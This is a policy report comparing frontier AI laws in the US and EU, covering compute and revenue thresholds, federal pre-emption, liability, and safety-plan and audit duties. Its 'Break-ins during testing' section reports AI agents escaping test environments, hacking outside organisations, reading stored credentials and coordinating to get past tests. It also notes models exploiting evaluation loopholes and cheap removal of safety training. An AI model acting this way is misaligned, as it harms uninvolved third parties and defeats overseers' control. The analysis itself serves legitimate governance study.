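Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a longer draft they had published in June. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) objected that the draft's thresholds counted only revenue, so a rich laboratory without any could train frontier models and have no obligations under the law. It called this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion.

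The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. The lowest covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large" developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Officials would check the totals on the first day of each month and include affiliated companies.

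The Canary Institute was pleased that the lowest tier has no revenue floor, but it seems optimistic to have expected this to reveal what Sutskever's company was doing. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a developer publishes its report before or when it deploys a model, and the bill defines deployment as making the model available to outsiders. A laboratory that uses its models only internally would therefore have to report only incidents. It would also stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, because the higher tiers require revenue as well. The loophole is narrower than it was in June, but a company without that revenue could still spend $10 billion without having to hire an auditor.

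The bill also does not define "gross revenues". A laboratory that keeps $4 billion in the bank at 4 percent earns $160 million a year in interest. If that interest counts, the laboratory would pass the $50 million revenue test within four months, even with no customers.

### Federal pre-emption and the lawsuits

Technology companies want a federal law that would pre-empt, or displace, state AI laws, but so far Congress has not passed one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

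An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the order depends on the courts agreeing with the task force. Courts have had little chance to rule on the question. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a broader law covering systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are void where they conflict with a federal scheme. Neither the lawsuits nor the statement tested the frontier laws, which require companies to publish and report information but mostly do not regulate their products.

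Political pressure has had more effect, as in Utah. The state's HB 286 would have used California's two thresholds, 10^26 FLOP of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue, and it passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who has since won a Senate seat, plans to reintroduce it.

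The June House draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing as written because of the ban on state regulation. The narrower July bill would bar new state duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

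Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary in which federal law would be a floor and states could keep more protective laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. No new text had appeared by the end of November. The bill never left committee, and it will have to be reintroduced after it lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027.

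A federal floor would be hard to apply because Illinois's law and the House bill have different thresholds. For example, two developers might both have models above 10^26 FLOP. The first has $600 million a year in revenue and has spent $700 million on AI over three years. Illinois would require it to have a yearly audit, but the House bill wouldn't. The second has $20 million a year in revenue and has spent $2 billion on AI over the same period. The House bill would require it to have the audit, but Illinois wouldn't. Illinois's law is therefore more protective for the first company and less protective for the second, and a court would have to decide whether to compare the statutes as wholes or firm by firm. Applying both laws would be simplest, and each company would get the stricter result.

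The industry's best argument for a single rulebook is weaker for frontier AI laws than elsewhere. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued on 1 December that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses the most. That may well be true of the state rules on age checks he also mentioned, but nobody trains a model with 10^26 operations on a small budget. At the rate used earlier, 10^15 operations per second per chip, one training run takes about 28 million chip-hours, or $56 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

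### Four firms

The second table applies the laws to four invented companies.

- **The software company** earns $60 billion a year, mostly from office programs, has spent $24 billion on AI in three years, and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.
- **The laboratory** is the one from the start of the report. It has now spent $3 billion, has no revenue, and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
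- **The foreign developer** earns $150 million a year and publishes the weights of its model, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for anyone to download.
- **The startup** earns $4 million a year. It takes somebody else's model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and adapts it for hospitals with another 10^23.

| Firm | California and New York | Illinois | EU, if the model is on sale there | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
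| Software company | all duties | all duties, yearly audit | heavier duties | top tier |
| Laboratory | release and incident reports | few or none | heavier duties | lowest tier |
| Foreign developer | none | none | heavier duties | none |
| Startup | none | none | none as the maker of a model | probably none |

Every law covers the software company, and would even if its AI division had never sold anything, because the revenue threshold counts the whole group's sales, including office software. Even if the software company and the laboratory train equally dangerous models, in America only the software company has to publish a framework. The cost of the paperwork can't justify that difference, since a laboratory that raised $4 billion can afford it too.

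Counting the whole group's revenue can bring in a company that would otherwise fall below the threshold. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that xAI expected about $500 million in revenue that year and was spending about $1 billion a month. On its own, xAI might have stayed under California's revenue threshold for a while, but it had merged with the social network X that March, and X's sales count toward the total.

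American law doesn't cover the foreign developer, because its model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The model is at five times the EU threshold, so publishing the weights doesn't exempt the developer there. It must test the model, reduce the risks and appoint a representative in the EU. It is unclear whether the EU could collect a fine from a company with no European assets, and by the time it tried, people would have copied the weights. Rules on open-weight models therefore have little effect unless they work before release.

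The statutes are hardest to apply to the startup. California's definition adds the computing used for later changes to that used for the original run, which could make the startup's hospital model a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing to train the model, so the startup isn't one. The House bill also adds the two amounts together, but it is less explicit about whose computing counts. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal maker if the modification takes more than a third of the original computing, and the startup used one two-thousandth.

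Exempting the hospital startup from these duties seems right, since it couldn't explain how someone else trained the model. But the same exemption would also cover a firm with worse intentions. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200. A threshold based on the modifier's computing, spending or revenue won't catch changes like this. The duty has to fall either on the company that releases the weights, which must consider beforehand what others could do with them, or on the person who misuses them.

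### The case for revenue

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants thresholds based on revenue. Its strongest argument is that a threshold based on training cost can cover an AI startup before it has customers, while it is paying for training with money it can raise only once or twice. A $100 million training-cost threshold, like the one in New York's original bill, would apply to such a company when it is still finishing its model and has forty engineers and perhaps one lawyer. A revenue threshold would apply only after customers start paying. Revenue is also easy to check, because accountants already audit it, and it partly tracks the risk of harm, since a company with more sales usually has more users.

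But the danger from a model begins before the revenue does. Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model in March 2027, opens a paid service in October, and takes in $80 million by December and $700 million in 2028. California looks at revenue from the previous calendar year, so the laboratory would become a large developer in January 2029, 22 months after the model existed. The House bill would do better because it checks monthly. If sales came in evenly, the laboratory would pass $50 million by the start of December 2027 and, provided it had also spent $1 billion, would have 90 days to publish a framework.

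The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, shows how coverage rules can miss serious risks. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a system that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from that system in the prior year, so a new model would normally be exempt in its first year. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The breach began during a test with an unreleased model, and the bill covers neither tests nor unreleased models.

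Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in a revenue threshold. It invested in Safe Superintelligence and led a $2 billion round for Thinking Machines Lab, and such a threshold would exempt both because they raised their money before they had products to sell. That interest doesn't refute the argument about timing, which is good for a startup with $20 million but poor for one with $2 billion.

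### Covering the company

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a different approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Entity-based regulation means rules triggered by features of the company, whatever model it is training. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested using a company's annual spending on AI research and development as the trigger, with $1 billion as an illustrative figure.

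Their reason is that much of the danger comes from how a company operates rather than from any single model. A developer may use a model internally for months before release. It may have weak protection against theft, or research methods that would let a thief build something just as good. It may run thirty versions of a model at once, none of which is obviously "the" model. A rule about the company covers all of this without an argument over which version counts. It also still works if developers stop relying on bigger training runs to improve models, because they will still have to pay researchers and run computers. The Hugging Face breach is good evidence for this view, since it came out of OpenAI's internal testing and did not involve a product on sale.

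A $1 billion line would also leave nearly every startup alone, which answers a large part of the investors' complaint.

Spending is harder to audit than revenue, though, because someone must decide what it was for. A software company may buy a $6 billion data centre and use it partly for its customers' websites and partly for training. If it assigns 20 percent of the cost to AI development, it has spent $1.2 billion and is over the $1 billion threshold. If it assigns 15 percent, it has spent $900 million and is under. It could choose either share in good faith. The House bill deals with part of this problem by counting money when the company pays it, regardless of how accountants treat it. As a result, chips bought 37 months ago don't count, even if they are still used to train models. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer just under $1 billion could move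 into the tier that requires an audit by hiring more people to test its models for danger. This could discourage such hiring.

A spending threshold also misses dangerous capabilities that are cheap to develop. If a method leaks and a company with $50 million can copy what cost its inventor billions, the company is exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, like a compute threshold, works best while dangerous capabilities stay expensive.

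### Compute as a cheap first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best available way to choose which models deserve a closer look, and that evaluations of those models should then decide which duties follow. They don't claim that a model above the threshold is dangerous. The compute figure is available before training starts, and an outsider can check it against the chips and the electricity bill. Because computing costs money, the threshold also exempts nearly everyone who couldn't afford to comply.

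Suppose developers release 200 general-purpose models in a year, and a serious test for dangerous capabilities costs $2 million per model. Testing them all would cost $400 million. Using a compute threshold to screen for the 15 largest would cut that to $30 million. The threshold is worth having if the 185 untested models would do less than $370 million of harm that testing could have prevented. That might be safe to assume for ordinary software defects, but not if one of those models could help somebody make a pathogen, because a single successful attempt could do more harm than that.

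The filter's value depends on how many dangerous models it misses, and that number has probably grown. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of it. Developers now get much of their improvement afterwards, from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the cost of turning its base model V3 into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000, against about $5.6 million for V3's final training run. Spending about 5 percent more on computing therefore produced a very different model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about five months earlier.

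The American laws count computing used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so they handle part of this. They don't count the computing a model uses when it runs, so a company can run a model for hours on one problem, or have it make a thousand attempts, without getting closer to the 10^26 threshold. They also don't count the computing used to train a larger model when a smaller one learns to imitate its answers. New York's original bill had a special trigger for such copies. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relation between computing and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds. That is right, but it is harder to say what a regulator should use instead for a model that nobody has trained yet.

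*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the governor's request, compares possible measures for deciding which companies a law covers. It considers when a regulator can know each measure, how easy it is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three. Safety test results and the number of people a model affects are closer to what a regulator cares about, but they are available only late, and tests are hard to standardise. The report finds compute the most attractive measure of a model's cost, best used together with other measures. It opposes generic thresholds based on the developer's size, partly because a company with few employees can build a very influential model.

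Three months later California adopted a test that combined compute with revenue, a generic measure of the developer's size. The report's reasoning would have supported pairing compute with something closer to risk. For example, the law could have required developers to run a short set of capability tests on any model above 10^25 FLOP, and required the framework and audit from those whose models did badly, whatever their revenue. This would have covered the laboratory and probably the foreign developer. But companies would have had an incentive to test gently, so an outsider would have had to run the tests or at least choose them.

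### Moving the line

The California report also asked legislators to provide for changing the thresholds and, if necessary, the metric they use. Nobody disputes this recommendation, but the arguments for it support opposite changes.

Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continues, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in January 2026 will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in January 2028 and about 1.6 × 10^24 in January 2030. If a model of that quality can help someone build a weapon, it will still be able to when training it takes a sixty-fourth of the computing, so the threshold should fall. But computing is also getting cheaper, so more companies will cross 10^26 with models that are ordinary by then, such as a supermarket chain's shopping assistant. If the law is meant for the few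 developers who might produce something nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on whether the law targets a fixed level of danger or the newest models. Models at a fixed level also become less worrying if defences improve, for instance if software companies use them to repair the flaws that attackers would exploit. Most of these laws were written with both aims but set only one threshold.

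The EU Commission can raise or lower its threshold without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Under the House bill, the new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could only raise them. The official would also have to set them so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If the dangerous models turn out to be small, no regulation could do that, because it would require lowering the thresholds. The Canary Institute asked the sponsors to let the official lower the compute threshold as well, which would require changing one word, "increase", to "adjust".

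## Frontier AI developers compared with other software firms

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have put duties on companies that train very large AI models. Those duties do not apply to an accounting-software firm, and whether that is fair depends partly on the duties such a firm already has. In the United States, it has few beyond those in its own contracts. In the EU, it has many more than it did two years ago, because two laws that cover ordinary software reached their first deadlines in late 2026.

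### American software law

Most American software comes with a licence written by the seller, which typically provides the program "as is", excludes compensation for lost business and limits any claim to the price paid. Courts usually enforce these terms between companies. Mortenson, a building contractor, submitted a bid that was $1.95 million too low because of a bug in its bidding program. The program's maker, Timberline, already knew about the bug, but in 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington State held Mortenson to the licence, which ruled out such damages.

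A licence binds only the customer. But in most states, the economic loss rule usually stops a stranger from suing a careless company over lost money if there was no injury or damage to property. Someone with a physical injury has a much better chance.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including false claims about security. The video-call company Zoom agreed in 2020 to a security programme with an outside assessment every two years, after the commission accused it of exaggerating its encryption. Other rules depend on what the software does. For example, the Food and Drug Administration regulates many programs that help diagnose patients.

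Some judges may be willing to go further. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI under product liability law after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The parties later agreed to settle, so the ruling remains preliminary.

### Two European laws for all software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, from baby monitors to computer games. Since 11 September 2026, their makers have had 24 hours to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, and 72 hours to send fuller details, according to the European Commission's guide to the reporting rules, *Cyber Resilience Act*. The main duties start on 11 December 2027, when makers will have to design products securely, keep a risk assessment up to date and deal with flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected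 life if that is shorter.

Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* says the law exempts no firm because of its size or revenue, though officials can't fine small firms for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. The law doesn't cover software that people use only through a browser, so it seems to exclude a chatbot's website but cover the chatbot's phone app and the servers that the app needs. The law itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), leaves most cloud services to a separate directive, which covers medium-sized and larger providers.

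The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as a product. To get compensation, an injured person must prove that the program was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. If technical complexity makes that proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The liability cannot be excluded by contract, and it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.

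Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property or data that they use professionally. If a faulty accounting program wiped a dentist's laptop, she could claim for her holiday photographs but not for her patients' invoices.

The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A May 2026 correction set that date, though law firms' summaries still tend to give 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. This is another case of grandfathering, and it helps the accounting firm more than an AI developer that releases a new model every few months.

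National parliaments must also pass laws to implement the directive. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries had published drafts. Ireland, where many American software companies have their European headquarters, still had no published draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Until a country acts, an injured person there can't rely on the directive alone to sue a private company. Britain is further behind, with its Law Commission consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

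| | Ordinary software, US | Ordinary software, EU | Frontier developers' extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | mainly data breaches | first warning within 24 hours | normally 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Planning for risks | no general duty | risk assessment for each product, from December 2027 | published safety plan for large developers |
| Outside checks | in some sectors, or as part of a settlement | for a minority of products | yearly audit in Illinois, from 2028 |
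| Compensation | mostly a matter of contract | strict liability to people, not companies | none |

The gap between the rules for frontier AI developers and those for other software firms is therefore large in America and much smaller in Europe. For reporting deadlines, the gap has even reversed, since the maker of a photo-editing program sold in the EU has less time to report an attack than a frontier developer in California. The EU also has no special liability rule for AI. The Commission proposed one in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

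### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported a count by the research organisation METR of roughly 700 agents taking part over six days, whereas earlier accounts had mentioned one or two. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, mostly about how to get past the test.

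The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI had not disclosed this.

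Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test sessions. On 30 July it announced that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models had internet access because of a mistake, not because they had broken out, although their instructions said they had no access. One model found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and treated the signs that the company was real as part of the exercise. Another stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests* reported that two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

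The review had also missed some sessions. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. The company identified two recurring problems in its models. They discounted evidence that they were on the live internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a group that studies AI hacking, suspects that other leading companies have had incidents they missed or kept quiet.

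### What is different about a frontier model

Hugging Face and the organisations that Claude entered had not agreed to take part in any test. An accounting program can also hurt people who never bought it, but normally through a customer who chose the program, can check its results and can stop using it, whereas the 2026 break-ins had no customer in between.

European law for ordinary software would have done little about these cases. Hugging Face is a company, so it couldn't claim under the Product Liability Directive, which also covers only data that a product destroys or corrupts, not data that it copies. The Cyber Resilience Act requires reports about products on the EU market, and these were tests. The victim would be more likely to have a duty to report under that law, if the break-in had weakened software it supplies. American criminal law on hacking generally requires intent, and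 nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to attack Hugging Face.

The argument for treating frontier AI developers differently also rests on how AI agents work. A conventional program follows steps that programmers wrote, so they can usually find the faulty step when it goes wrong. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses and may change along the way. Regulation normally assumes that a firm can predict the risks of its activities and put controls in place. They argue that this assumption fails when even the developer can't predict which means an agent will choose. An agent can explain its choices, but the explanation may be false.

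Unpredictability also weakens liability. In most negligence cases a firm is responsible only for harm it could have foreseen. The EU directive goes further than negligence law, but a maker can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer of unpredictable systems can use that defence more easily than a maker of accounting programs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The July break-in makes the defence harder to use for one kind of harm, because no developer can now claim that an escape from a hacking test was unforeseeable.

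### Uses, outages and labels

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent critics of the idea that AI needs its own kind of safety law. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly and under human control. They had argued earlier that safety isn't a property of a model. A model can write a persuasive email without any information about whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, so they argued that the defences belong in email filters, banks and the criminal law. Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur, made the same point in 2024 by comparing models to electric motors, arguing that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by inspecting its motor.

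This seems right for the fraudulent email. Fraud is a crime whatever software the fraudster uses, and a developer can't track what happens to each message. Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft funded, give a related reason not to put every duty on developers. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, while firms that adapt a model for hospitals or banks know how it will be used but may not know its weaknesses.

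The argument is much weaker for the 2026 break-ins, because they happened before anyone outside had used the models. OpenAI built the agents, set their goals and ran them, so it filled every role in the supply chain. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the ordinary remedies still apply, such as isolating test machines and monitoring network traffic. The Anthropic cases support them, since any software company could make a mistake like a misplaced internet connection. But their answer is about which precautions work, so a legislator can accept it and still require the companies that run such tests to take those precautions.

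Critics can also point out that ordinary software has done more damage so far. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The insurer Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have described nothing that suggests a loss on that scale. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and claimed $500 million, while CrowdStrike said its contract capped its liability at a few million. In 2025 a Georgia judge let most of Delta's case continue. A federal judge in Texas dismissed a claim by stranded passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, because federal airline law barred it.

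This is a good argument for heavier duties on security software that runs on millions of machines, but not for lighter duties on AI developers, because the danger of one product doesn't reduce the danger of another. It was also easier to work out what had gone wrong in the CrowdStrike case. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes and explained the error within weeks, while the outside analysis of the Hugging Face break-in ran to 91 pages and covered only one week of it.

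Special duties also give firms a reason to call themselves something else. Uber told California's regulators that it was a software company, and an AI developer could say that it makes office software or research prototypes. A law that counts training operations is harder to avoid this way, because the count is the same whatever the company calls the model. Developers could still stay under a threshold by splitting a system into several models. For example, a company could train two separate models with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each and sell them as one service that sends every question to the better one. It would have used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but neither model would reach the American threshold of 10^26. Rules based on total spending on AI would cover such a company.

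The label "ordinary software firm" is becoming less useful as more office and accounting programs include AI models. It is better to distinguish firms by their activities, since an accounting firm that buys a model to sort receipts does not train frontier models or run them in hacking tests.

### A duty to publish a safety plan

In the Chicago taxi case, Posner asked whether a difference in rules was arbitrary or defensible. A duty on frontier developers to publish a safety plan easily passes that test, because legislators can point to actual break-ins, which are stronger evidence than Chicago had about part-time drivers' mileage. Legislators may leave out CrowdStrike because the US Supreme Court has long allowed legislatures to deal with a problem one step at a time.

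In America the greater risk comes from free speech law. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social networks report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to express views on controversial subjects. Courts far more readily uphold rules that make a company disclose facts about its product. A safety plan contains both facts, such as who approves a release, and judgements, such as whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A requirement to disclose one will probably survive, but this is less certain than it would be under rational-basis review alone.

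Under the EU's proportionality test, the government would have to show that the plan suits its aim and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. Suppose a plan costs a developer $2 million a year to write and maintain, and guards against a harm of $1 billion, California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The plan pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of that harm by 0.2 percentage points. If the worst harm an accounting firm could cause were $20 million in wrong tax bills, a plan with the same cost would have to cut the yearly chance by 10 percentage points, which is implausible for a written plan.

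Even the smaller reduction needs evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published safety frameworks long before 2026, and the break-ins still happened. A government would do better to argue that the plan lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised. The duty clearly suits that aim, provided the plan has to cover tests inside the company as well as products on sale.

A developer could propose voluntary plans as a milder alternative to a duty. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025, so many companies would publish them without being required to. But a company can withdraw a voluntary plan when it becomes inconvenient, and the companies that never publish one are probably those a regulator should worry about most. That so many companies volunteer also suggests that the duty isn't a heavy burden. The duty would go further than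 needed if it made developers publish details that help a thief, or if it covered firms like the hospital startup.

### A duty to accept an outside audit

An outside audit is more expensive and intrusive, but American courts would still uphold requiring one only of frontier AI developers. A legislator need only suppose that companies sometimes miss their own mistakes, and Anthropic missed one even after reviewing 141,006 sessions.

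Under the proportionality test, the outcome depends on the scope of the audit. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face break-in, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios found warning signs from weeks earlier, and OpenAI's own report describes agents finding a weakness in one of its test machines on 19 July. METR also saw only some of the company's data. METR's later agreement with Anthropic is better. It initially runs for eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, and gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and access to employees, who may share confidential information.

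Both companies invited the auditors and agreed the terms, and either could have refused. A law could require a minimum level of access for auditors. Without such a law, an audit may only check whether a company followed its own paperwork. Illinois's audit is open to this criticism, because if the developer's framework says little about hacking tests, the auditor can give a clean report without looking at any. Such an audit would struggle to pass the EU test, because it imposes most of the cost and achieves little of the aim.

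A milder rule would require an audit only after an incident, much as Zoom accepted outside assessments only after the Federal Trade Commission's complaint. That works when somebody notices the incident. Anthropic started its review because of what had happened at OpenAI, and found break-ins that were up to three months old. Two of the victims didn't know about the break-ins, so they would not have reported them. A yearly audit that samples test sessions has a reasonable chance of finding such cases, so the government could show that the milder rule isn't enough for companies that run these tests.

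An EU court would also ask whether the government treats similar dangers consistently. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act factsheet* (2022), written when the law was still a proposal, makers of about 90 percent of products, such as photo editors and games, would assess themselves. Makers of the other 10 percent, including firewalls and password managers, would have to follow a recognised standard or go to an outside assessor. The EU therefore already sorts ordinary software by what could go wrong, and an outside audit for frontier developers extends that practice. By the same reasoning, the accounting firm should be treated like the makers of photo editors, and auditing it every year would go further than needed.

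## New AI developers compared with established ones

A yearly outside audit may suit every company that runs hacking tests on frontier models, but it burdens some more than others. Legislators must decide whether a two-year-old company should face the same audit as OpenAI, a lighter one or a stricter one. That depends partly on whether newer developers take less care, which two groups of researchers have helped to assess by scoring the companies.

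### How newer and older developers score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026. It also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, each deciding how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

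Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed only the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores those of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table shows both results for the nine companies in the index.

| Developer | Started | Index grade, mid-2026 (A+ is 4.3) | SaferAI framework score |
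|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2015 | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | 2004 | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | 2019 | D− (0.88) | no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | D− (0.87) | no framework |
| xAI | 2023 | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | F (0.47) | no framework |
| Mistral | 2023 | F (0.33) | no framework |

The three companies that failed the index all started in 2023. If scores were unrelated to age, the three youngest of the nine companies would have a 1 in 84 chance of taking the bottom three places, though people who look for patterns after seeing the scores usually find some. Age explains little among the other six. Anthropic, the youngest of them, came first, and Alibaba Cloud, one of the oldest, barely passed.

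The link with age is also weak among companies that have published a framework. xAI scored the same as the chip maker Nvidia, which is thirty years older. The Korean internet company Naver, which started in 1999, scored 10 percent. G42, an Abu Dhabi company that started in 2018, scored higher than Google DeepMind, but SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Newer companies were more likely to publish nothing. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that promised a framework around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and had not produced one, including Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI). All six started in 2019 or later.

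Both sets of scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, which favours those with large policy teams. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Its indicators are also open to criticism, because companies score points for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. A developer could reject that call and still test its models carefully.

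However, a lack of disclosure does not fully explain the newcomers' low grades. In "current harms", the area that relies most on tests outsiders can run, xAI and Mistral each got an F and DeepSeek got a D−. Meta also got a D−.

A company may also fail to follow its framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without the document that would normally contain them. They could not distinguish a careful company with a brief framework from a careless one with a well-written framework.

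Newer developers have not obviously improved over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) found a clear gap between the top three companies and the rest. By the following summer, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen from D to F, OpenAI and Z.ai had also declined, and only Meta had improved.

The established companies' standards also change. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. A law that asked newcomers only to match common practice would therefore get looser whenever the leaders relaxed their own rules. It would also set a low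 standard from the start, since the median framework scored 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied its rivals' best provision on each point would score 54 percent.

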